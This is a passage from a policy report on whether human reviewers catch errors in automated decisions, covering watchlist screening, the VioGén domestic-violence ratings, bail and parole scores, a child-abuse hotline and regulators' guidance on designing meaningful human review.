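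The government says that staff review every match. The unit had 100 employees in June 2026. If all of them reviewed matches, each would have about 11 cases per working day. If only a third did, they would still have about 15 minutes per case, whereas some Dutch parking operators reportedly go through dozens of images a minute. But the workload is growing faster than the staff. Cases rose by 15% from 2024 to 2025, and the number of employees rose by about 8% between the two answers.

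It is harder to tell whether the reviewers were right. Alerts about objects, which can include stolen or lost passports, accounted for 76,204 of the referrals in 2025, and the government hasn't evaluated their outcomes. Of the roughly 24,000 other referrals, about half led officers to the right person: they found the passenger and confirmed the match in 12,819 cases, including 1,556 where the alert was for arrest. This proportion is a rough estimate because the government may not count referrals and cases in the same way. The other half weren't necessarily mistakes, since some people book a flight and never board it.

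Patterns produced under 2% of the cases in 2025, and the government doesn't report separately how many of those matches the reviewers rejected. Rejecting all of them instead of none would have changed the overall rejection rate by less than two percentage points, so that rate is very little help in assessing the patterns. Reviewers probably find a pattern match harder to judge than a shared name, because checking a passport number can't settle whether someone is a smuggler. In October 2025 Germany was using 83 patterns, the oldest in use since December 2021.

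Germany has adopted the court's six-month limit and automatically deleted 585 million records in 2025. The ruling has had less effect on how many flights Germany screens. Under the judgment, a state may screen all flights within the EU only for a limited time and in response to a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise it must select routes or airports for which it has specific indications. By the end of 2025 Germany was screening every incoming route from the rest of the EU and 235 outgoing ones, based on what it calls a risk assessment. It screened about 540,000 flights on such routes in 2024 and 632,000 in 2025. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a selection may cover practically all flights if the authorities have assessed them individually, but it mentions this possibility mainly for small countries with few airports.

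Two EU regulations adopted after the judgment will require airlines to send passport data to the member states through a central router. Authorities could then check booking details against travel documents, which should eliminate some matches between people who merely share a name before an employee reviews them. The router was still under construction in June 2026.

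## Risk scores shown to police officers and judges

A risk score is harder to check than a watchlist match, which a passport can settle, because the score predicts what somebody will do and the official who reads it can change the outcome. If the police protect a woman whom software rates as in danger and nobody attacks her, either the score was wrong or the protection worked. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers, working mostly in the United States, have still found ways to estimate whether officials make better decisions when they depart from a score.

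### How VioGén rates the danger to a woman

Spain's interior ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman will suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. The police have assessed more than 831,500 women with it, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that contains the current rules.

An officer interviews the woman, checks her account against other sources where possible, and fills in a form. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes the previous version, which had 35 indicators covering past violence, the man's behaviour, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. A formula combined the answers into a risk level, using weights that the ministry kept secret. In 2019 the ministry added a separate calculation for lethal violence, based on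 13 of the indicators. If this calculation showed a high risk of homicide, the system automatically raised a low rating to medium or high.

Officers can raise the rating if they notice signs of danger that the form doesn't cover, but they can't lower it. The order describes the officer as making the final decision, whether or not it agrees with the software, yet its detailed rules allow only increases. The restriction makes sense if an unnecessary patrol is a much smaller mistake than leaving a woman unprotected, but it prevents officers from correcting a rating that is too high.

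The current version, VioGén-2, came into use in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025), though Martínez, García and colleagues date the launch to January 2025. New rules that took effect at the end of June 2025 abolished the lowest of the five old ratings, "no appreciable risk", partly because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. The remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme. Each comes with compulsory protection, such as occasional patrols near the woman's home from the medium level upwards. The police must reassess an extreme case within 72 hours and a low one within 60 or 90 days, depending on whether a court order is in force. VioGén-2 doesn't use machine learning, and its thresholds don't change as it processes cases.

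### Where the 95% comes from

Spanish police officers are usually said to accept VioGén's risk rating in 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that the software in effect decides how much protection a woman gets. Eticas (2024) attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a study from that year. Spanish officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but they may have counted again or repeated the old result. Either way, the figure predates VioGén-2.

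The 95% figure may also understate the officers' influence, because they supply the answers from which the software calculates the rating. Two police officers told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item on the form requires a judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may answer the doubtful items in a way that raises the rating, without having to override it. That case would appear in the statistics as an acceptance.

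A low override rate also does not prove that officers are careless. Martínez Garay summarises a 2016 study that followed 407 cases for three months. In the table, "some risk" combines the low, medium and high ratings.

| | New report of violence | No new report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some risk | 17 | 179 | 196 |
| No appreciable risk | 3 | 208 | 211 |

Officers with perfect foresight would have raised the ratings of only three of the 211 women in the bottom group. They might also have raised some of the 157 low ratings in the group above, but most of those women also reported no further violence. Some of the women who reported none may still have suffered it, and others may have been safe because the police protected them.

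A judicial review examined the cases of 98 murdered women, and The Star reports that 55 of them (56%) had a negligible or low rating. In the 2016 study, about 90% of the women had one of those two ratings. The comparison is rough because the two groups come from different sources, but it suggests that the ratings contain some information about the risk of being killed. Martínez Garay urges caution in blaming the software for these deaths, because homicide is so rare that any attempt to predict it produces a great many false alarms.

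These figures don't show whether officers raise the right ratings. Checking this would require the ministry to publish what happened to the women whose ratings officers raised and to similar women whose ratings they left alone. Most of the research comes from people involved in the system. In The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022), the researcher Juan Jose Medina Ariza describes the published results as relatively positive but notes that critics object to this lack of independence.

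### From a score to a bail recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or get arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 such cases, which 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

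The city's software adds up points for factors such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It calculates one total for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of a missed court date, and converts each into a score from 1 to 6. The city recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrests and release for all others, in most cases with regular check-ins. This threshold is a policy choice, because the city could have recommended detention from a score of 5 upwards without changing any of the predictions.

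Judges can override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. The next table applies their override rates to 1,000 typical defendants.

| | Software recommends release | Software recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 840 | 160 |
| Override rate | 12% | 54% |
| Overrides | about 100 | about 86 |

The software recommends release far more often than detention, so slightly more than half of all overrides went against the defendant, even though the 54% makes the judges look lenient. Some of these defendants stayed in jail because they couldn't pay the bail the judge had set.

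### Comparing judges at equal release rates

A judge who jails nearly everyone will see few new arrests among the people he or she releases. To measure skill rather than strictness, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. As an invented example, suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 800 | 600 |
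| Released defendants with a new arrest or missed court date | 96 (12%) | 66 (11%) |
| The same, if the algorithm chose whom to release | 112 (14%) | 54 (9%) |

The defendants Judge B releases have a lower rate of misconduct than Judge A's, but only because B releases fewer people. If the algorithm released the 600 defendants with the lowest scores, 9% of them would commit misconduct, so B's choices are worse than the algorithm's. Judge A's choices are better than the algorithm's, because A releases as many people as it would and fewer of them commit misconduct.

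The last row is difficult to calculate in a real court because the algorithm would release some people whom Judge A jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues use the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random, so that different judges see similar defendants. If, among defendants like the 800 with the lowest scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, a straight line through these points gives 14% for a judge who releases them all, which is the estimate for the algorithm.

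By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. A later version by Angelova and colleagues, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, has the same main result.

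The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the analysis ignores the random assignment and allows that the jailed defendants might all have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers got similar answers with several other methods of extrapolation, which makes the finding more credible. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones. The outcome measure also counts new arrests, which depend on police activity as well as on what the defendant did.

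The better judges had similar backgrounds to the others, except that far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores, so a court couldn't have identified its best judges from their override rates. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, and too little to specific warnings in the report. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

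In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting bail. The better ones attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

A judge who sees only a risk score still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A recommendation also implies how much risk is acceptable, and it can influence the judge even if the score stays the same. Researchers could measure this effect in Kentucky because judges there already had access to risk levels when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

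Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the state introduced no such recommendation. After the change, judges decided against money bail about 50% more often for the low and moderate groups. Part of that increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. After this adjustment, the recommendation alone raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

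Another comparison supports this. The score gave judges almost no new information about people accused of minor offences who had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors, yet the share of lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the official advice can share the blame with whoever designed it, while a judge who overrode it takes the blame alone. The results fit this theory, although they don't show what the judges were thinking. If the theory is right, a high acceptance rate may reflect fear of blame more than trust in the software. Similarly, a Spanish officer who doubts a low rating could leave it unchanged because that decision is easy to defend.

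### Parole officers in Georgia

The evidence on parole officers is more favourable to overrides. In the US state of Georgia, software gives each person released on parole a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. The officer can choose a stricter or more lenient level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cutoff between two levels.

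| | People | Rearrested within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Officer followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Officer chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Officer chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

The override rate was about 26%. After adjusting for differences such as age and criminal record, Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower. More lenient overrides made no significant difference to rearrests, which suggests that officers could spend less time on those people without much added crime.

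The parole study doesn't show that the officers predicted reoffending better than the software, because it measures the combined effect of their choices and the supervision that followed. Stricter supervision might have reduced rearrests just as much for people chosen at random. The bail study, by contrast, compares two ways of choosing whom to release.

Assamidanov and Powell argue that their estimate is cautious because officers tend to choose stricter supervision for people they consider dangerous. The people officers chose were more likely to have a record of violence. But they were also older on average and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crimes and drug offences, which normally suggests a lower chance of rearrest. The adjustments account for recorded differences, but not for anything else the officers noticed. Powell also works for the department that supervises the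 parolees. The results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than the bail study.

### A software fault at a child-abuse hotline

The strongest evidence that staff can recognise wrong scores comes from outside law enforcement. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Software uses county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm to the child. If the score is high enough, the county investigates by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

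For a time, a software fault produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with those the software should have calculated. Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test with volunteers, because experienced staff were making real decisions.

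A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the software would have produced when working properly. A correctly calculated score can still predict poorly for a particular child. The study therefore shows that staff responded to a technical fault, but not that they could have predicted harm better than the working software.

Police officers may find it harder to do the same. Hotline staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's history, so they had some of the information the software had got wrong. An officer in London who receives a face match has two pictures and perhaps half a minute to compare them. A Dutch parking operator sees the same photographs as the software. A Spanish officer assessing a victim of domestic violence is in a better position because he has just interviewed her. But he also fills in the form used for the rating, so if he misunderstands her, the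 mistake will affect both the rating and his own opinion of it, and he will have no reason to notice a conflict between them.

### Catching a faulty score and beating a sound one

The same person could catch errors in a broken system, as the hotline staff did, and fail to improve on a working one, as most of the bail judges did. Suppose a fault corrupts 20 scores in 1,000, and staff correct 15 of them. They also depart from 100 sound scores, making 40 decisions better and 60 worse. Overall, their overrides do slightly more harm than good, with 55 better decisions and 60 worse ones. If the fault corrupts 100 scores and the same staff, with the same habits, correct 75, their overrides make 115 decisions better and 60 worse.

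Human override is therefore most useful when software fails often or badly, provided the staff have another source of information. The parole and bail studies are harder to reconcile because they measure different things. Parole officers may know their cases better than bail judges, who mostly decide from a written report. But more information doesn't always help. All the bail judges had the same kind of report, with details the algorithm ignored, and only a minority used them to make better decisions. The others reacted to details that had little to do with the risk.

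VioGén's one-way rule limits the harm that such noise can do to a woman, because an officer who misreads her situation can't take away protection that the software has recommended. But officers might still raise many ratings after a widely reported murder because the case is on their minds, which would spread the available patrols more thinly.

### Who can contest a score

Under the 2025 rules, Spanish police must tell the woman being assessed her risk level and the most important factors behind it, and record that they have done so. Earlier, only 35% of women knew their score, according to Eticas. The assessment rules include no procedure for appealing the rating, but the police must reassess the case if they learn something new that could affect the risk, and a judge or prosecutor can also request a reassessment. A woman who thinks her rating is too low can bring new facts to an officer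 with the power to raise it. If she thinks the formula gives too little weight to a fact already on the form, she can't check this while the weights are secret.

The accused man would normally want a lower rating, which the officer can't give him. The rating and the answers behind it go into the police file for the court, and judges can consider them when deciding on a restraining order or even custody. His lawyer can then dispute the answers before a judge. Martínez Garay found no sign that courts generally impose such measures automatically because of a rating. Martínez Garay warns, however, that this would be much more questionable than police use of the ratings, since many cases rated high or extreme aren't followed by another attack.

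European law may also help both of them. If officers really accept 95% of ratings, a lawyer could argue by analogy with the SCHUFA judgment that the software makes the decision. The high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act also include assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which could bring VioGén under the right to an explanation. Martínez Garay doubts that VioGén counts as AI under the Act, because it doesn't learn or adapt. But the Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt, so the question is open.

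In the American city, the report to the bail judge lists the factors behind the score, so a defence lawyer could in principle point out a wrong conviction date. But the judge has generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. The defendant appears by video from jail, and the judge typically asks no questions. Public defenders provide only perfunctory information, according to Angelova and colleagues. The defendant can reach a human with full power to override the score, but usually too late to influence the first decision. American defendants can generally ask a court to review their bail afterwards, but may have to wait in jail for the review.

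Assamidanov and Powell describe no formal way for a parolee in Georgia to challenge a supervision level. But parolees report regularly to the officer who can change it, and can tell that officer about a new job or a stable home that the score doesn't reflect. A family reported to the Allegheny hotline has no such opportunity at the screening stage, because it usually learns of the report only when the county contacts it, after a staff member has decided whether to follow the score.

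## How to design human review that corrects errors

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could catch faulty scores because they heard the caller and could look up the family's history. Official rules on human oversight seldom require an agency to check whether its reviewers have any such advantage. Of the 41 policy documents in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. Green also found no policy that requires an agency to test how well its staff work with the software before deploying it.

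### Green's critique and alternative

Green argues that these rules mostly ask for something people can't do. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then expects the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the decision themselves. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

The presence of a human can also make a bad system look safe and give its owners someone to blame. Austria's employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm for its precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics complained. After a wrong face match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although the chief also said the software was wrong 96% of the time.

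Green wants agencies to explain in writing, before they may use a system, why software belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how reliable the software is and how much individual judgement the decision needs. Reliable software could largely decide simple matters alone. If the software is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people should decide without it. In between, people should decide without it unless research shows that it helps them. The agency must also show that its reviewers can do their job. It would test the arrangement in a laboratory with ordinary people, then with the officials who will use it, and monitor it after launch.

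In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Some replies accept much of this. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites cases in which oversight worked, such as drivers who took over from an autonomous car in time, but argues that the law should require tests of oversight because it has failed so often. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, would design the system assuming that reviewers will sometimes be careless or biased. He proposes rotating supervisors, having several people decide together, publishing test results and letting courts review the oversight.

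The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, treats human review as one safeguard among several. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. Taken literally, this would rule out Queensland's phone-detection cameras, whose filter deliberately passes doubtful pictures to human reviewers. A fairer test is how many wrong flags remain after review.

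Green's own proposal is hardest to apply to predictions. An agency can test whether reviewers recognise a phone in a photograph, but testing bail decisions is harder because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Public approval is also an imperfect safeguard, because the people a system flags most often may be a small minority of voters.

### What happens when people review biased advice

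*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Software trained on the results predicted who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

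| Group | Professionals |
|---|---|
| No advice | 460 |
| Advice from "fair" software, which ignored gender and nationality | 474 |
| Advice from "generic" software, which used both and strongly favoured men | 477 |

The researchers warned the third group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it just as often as they followed the fair version. The fair software reduced gender bias but not bias about nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

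The generic software was also more accurate in the researchers' tests (about 91% compared with 85%), so anyone who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. The experiment is good evidence that people won't give up performance for fairness just because someone warns them. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice a plain mistake, such as a misread number plate.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it matched their own intuitive judgement, and explaining the advice did not change their trust in it. Such officers will reject some bad recommendations, but if their intuition is wrong in the same way as the software, they will take its advice as confirmation.

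Kuhl and Bush (2025) found in *When Bias Backfires* that biased advice can also be hard to notice. Their 294 participants chose between job candidates, first alone, then with advice that favoured one gender, then alone again. When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the advice around 70% of the time. Only eight people noticed the bias. Participants who had received no explanations kept favouring the same gender after the advice stopped, while those who had seen explanations of what would have changed the result leaned towards the other gender.

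Experience doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell sharply at every level of experience. In another study of 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations for antidepressants did more harm when they came with a simple explanation. Explanations seem to help mainly when the task is difficult, the explanation is easy to check and the reviewer has a reason to make the effort.

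### What regulators expect

The law gives little help with these details. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) criticises both laws for neglecting the quality of oversight, although Article 14 of the AI Act at least mentions automation bias. Regulators have tried to fill the gap with guidance.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March. It covers decisions under both the GDPR and the police directive, and consists largely of questions organisations should ask themselves, such as how many cases a reviewer handles a day and whether anyone gets into trouble for disagreeing with the software. The authority summarised the responses in May, in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Several respondents asked whether the draft was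 legally binding. Others warned, much as Green does, that reviewers can lend legitimacy to a system while taking the blame for choices made above them.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention in July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes the guidance as a set of requirements, but the AP's own *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents it as practical help. The guidance also leaves open what counts as a "decision" and when one "significantly" affects somebody. Even so, the AP has begun to use it. It asked the Dutch tax authority to submit a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its automated selection tools, and the AP's explanation of that request, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te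 maken*, cites the guidance.

*Human review*, part of the AI guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, sets out expectations that include a manageable caseload, qualified and independent reviewers, and a log of every override with the reasons. Testing reviewers with deliberately misleading cases is optional. That is a pity, because without such tests a caseload and a log show only that reviewers could have done their job, not whether they did.

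### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who first sees "93% match" or a red risk score tends to judge the other evidence in relation to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's answer, as some radiologists already do.

Making reviewers think about a case before they rely on the system's suggestion is one of the better-tested ideas. Green cites experiments in which it improved decisions. In one, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people plan low-carbohydrate meals with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design made them think first, but they liked those designs less. The evidence comes mainly from laboratories, so an enforcement agency would still have to test the method on its own cases.

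A judge could easily note a provisional bail decision before opening the risk report. Independent judgment is harder for someone reviewing traffic camera pictures, because they know the software flagged every picture in the queue. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in random cases that the software didn't select. If 200 unflagged pictures are mixed with 1,000 flagged ones, all without labels, the reviewer has to judge each picture without knowing whether the software flagged it. The reviewer then has 20% more pictures to check, and 200 drivers lose some privacy because the system would otherwise have deleted their pictures.

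The Dutch police experiment suggests that a case should also go to a colleague when the reviewer's answer differs from the system's advice. A reviewer who has already committed to an answer may reject any advice that contradicts it.

### Limits on time and caseload

The EDPS points out that a reviewer can confirm quickly that a picture shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. No single number of seconds suits every system. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises agencies to work through cases with their reviewers, using made-up data if necessary, to see how long the reviews take. An agency could also test its reviewers on the same pictures with limits of ten seconds, thirty seconds and two minutes per picture, then set the limit at the point where reviewers stop catching more errors when given more time.

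Aviation research supports the view that time pressure worsens automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after demanding cases, but these specific limits are only proposals.

A maximum number of cases per reviewer protects reviewers from the pressure to rush that a minimum creates. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were supposed to check the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices. A maximum can create a backlog if cameras produce more flags than staff can review, as in Athens. An agency can prevent this by letting unreviewed flags expire.

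### Authority to reject without penalty

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but their handbook stated that the system recorded every correction. A trainer warned some of them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Some managers discouraged or banned changes, and advisers rarely made any.

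The Polish advisers had the legal power to override but had good reason not to use it. An agency can reduce reviewers' fear of overriding by judging their accuracy over many cases and treating a single mistake as a reason to examine the process. The EDPS would also let reviewers stop the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. In Michigan, an employee with that power could have halted the averaging of wages.

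The evidence consists of case studies and interviews, because researchers can't easily assign real offices at random to punish or protect their staff. Protection also needs limits, because someone has to notice a reviewer who rejects flags for friends or approves everything to leave early. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that monitoring can discourage people from questioning the software, and that its effect depends heavily on how managers explain it.

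### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Busy reviewers will accept more doubtful flags if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written paragraph. The ICO's log of overrides and the Allegheny rule that staff need a supervisor's approval to override a flag both make rejection harder than acceptance, whatever their other merits. The Dutch draft is more balanced because reviewers are expected to be able to justify either decision.

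Nobody seems to have tested equal reasons in an enforcement office. A laboratory study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) offers some indirect support, because participants made fewer errors from relying on automation when they were held accountable for their accuracy.

The reason a reviewer gives should be short and refer to something the reviewer can see. For a camera that detects drivers using phones, the reviewer might mark the phone in the picture before accepting a flag, or choose "object is not a phone" before rejecting it. At ten seconds per flag, this would add about 28 hours of review time to a week with 10,000 flags. A free text box would take longer, and reviewers would soon start pasting the same sentence into it.

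### A second reviewer

Two people can check a flag independently or one after the other. Independent checks keep the first opinion from influencing the second. The agency also has to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and each reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong flags and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong flags accepted | Correct flags rejected |
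|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 45 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 1 | 88 |
| Two reviewers, both must reject | 19 | 2 |

With the last rule, adding a reviewer nearly doubles the number of wrong fines. Allowing either reviewer to reject a penalty makes more sense, because letting off a guilty driver is usually a smaller mistake than punishing an innocent one. The second reviewer then needs to see only the 865 flags that the first accepted, preferably without knowing about that decision.

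The example assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If five of the ten wrong flags missed by the first reviewer came from images too dark for anyone to judge, the second reviewer would miss those five too, and at least five wrong fines would go out instead of one. A second reviewer therefore helps most when they have information from a different source, such as the vehicle register or a phone call to the driver.

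The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must approve a decision, and cites the economist Jan Schikora. But in a laboratory bribery game, Schikora found that having two people decide together increased corrupt behaviour. The result shows that adding a second person doesn't automatically make a decision safer, though bribery is a different problem from a misread photograph and the finding doesn't discredit independent checks.

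### Known test cases in the queue

People tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. A reviewer whose software is nearly always right has the same difficulty noticing a wrong flag.

Airport security software routinely inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert and measures their performance. All three regulators suggest something similar for reviewers of automated decisions, but it remains a proposal for fines and police matches.

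A camera office could test its reviewers with planted photos of volunteers holding ice packs, shavers and real phones. The test needs photos both with and without phones, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every flag. If staff accept 8 of 100 planted wrong flags, their true miss rate is probably between 4% and 15%. The test cases should be as difficult as real ones, because obvious fakes would make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Each test photo also needs a reliable marker, hidden from reviewers, so that no volunteer is fined.

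### Audits of accepted and rejected flags

An audit can find mistakes that nobody expected, so it is a useful addition to planted cases, which measure how reviewers handle pictures that somebody thought of in advance. The EDPS recommends sampling decisions of both kinds and mentions 10% as a possible rate. But the number of cases matters more than the percentage. An office with 200 flags a week would audit only 20 at that rate, too few to draw much of a conclusion.

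Suppose an auditor re-examines 400 accepted flags and finds that 8, or 2%, were wrong. The true share is then probably between 1% and 4%. An office that issues 9,000 fines a week would be issuing roughly 90 to 350 wrong fines a week. The auditor can also check a smaller sample of rejected flags to see whether reviewers are letting real offences go.

The auditor must do more than look at the same photograph again, which is all Rotterdam's repeat check does. Contacting some of the drivers in the sample would reveal permits, deliveries and disabled cards that the photograph doesn't show.

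Some decisions have no agreed right answer to check against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about discrimination, which EU law assesses largely by context. Without an agreed fair outcome, it is hard to show that the software unduly influenced a reviewer.

Auditing is an established practice, but the EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened by the time an auditor looks, and that people outside the sample get no help. An agency can avoid some of this harm by drawing the sample before it sends the notices. The agency also has to keep some pictures of cleared drivers, which conflicts with the strict deletion rules in Queensland, California and London. A small random sample with blurred faces and a fixed deletion date would be a reasonable compromise.

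### A route for the person who was flagged

The notice should name a person or team that can change the decision and give a staffed phone number. The staff who answer need access to the file and the power to suspend collection, a power that Michigan's debt collection unit lacked.

The notice should include the evidence, or at least a direct link to it. For a camera fine, this means the full set of photographs or the uncut video, the time and place, what the software detected and whether a human checked it. Under the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines, an explanation should likewise enable people to check the data, ask for human intervention and challenge the decision, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*.

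Both the driver and the agency need deadlines. Four weeks would be enough for the agency to review most photographs. If it misses the deadline, the case could go automatically to an outside reviewer at the agency's expense. That would be better than cancelling every late case, as Los Angeles may have to do.

Nobody should have to pay a fine while its review is pending. Some people will request a review only to delay payment, and the agency could charge them modest interest if they lose. The cost is probably bearable, since people appeal only about 6% of Dutch traffic fines to the prosecutor, even though the appeal is free.

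The reviewer should be someone who took no part in the first decision and preferably works outside the office that made it. The driver must also be able to add evidence and explain it by phone. When an objection reveals a general fault, such as a missing permit update, the agency should search for everyone else the fault affected and refund them, including people who never objected.

### When the human has to answer at once

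A four-week wait does not help someone the police are holding in the street because of a wrong match. People in urgent cases need a live connection to a human, and that connection can fail in simple ways.

In 2019 Cogo Guebara saw a fight break out in a park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, and pressed the emergency button on a police patrol robot. According to NBC News, the robot played a recorded message telling her to step out of the way and continued on its route. The button wasn't yet connected to the police department, and its calls went to the manufacturer, Knightscope. Another bystander phoned 911. Having the button may have been worse than having none, because Guebara lost time on it.

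Some American dispatch centres now use AI voice agents to answer their non-emergency lines. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that more than a dozen were using an agent from the start-up Aurelian. It takes reports of problems like noise and stolen wallets, and is supposed to pass the call to a dispatcher if it detects an emergency.

If a caller reports a stolen wallet and then mentions that the thief is still outside, the software has to recognise that the call has become urgent. A dispatcher has to be free to take the call, able to see the caller's location and what he has already said, and authorised to send a car. If nobody picks up within a few seconds, the call must ring somewhere else. The caller should also be able to get a human by asking, because the software may not recognise the danger.

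Managers can test all this by calling in themselves at busy hours and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act. They should also listen to a sample of the calls that the software did not transfer, to find any emergencies it missed.

### How many reviewers it takes

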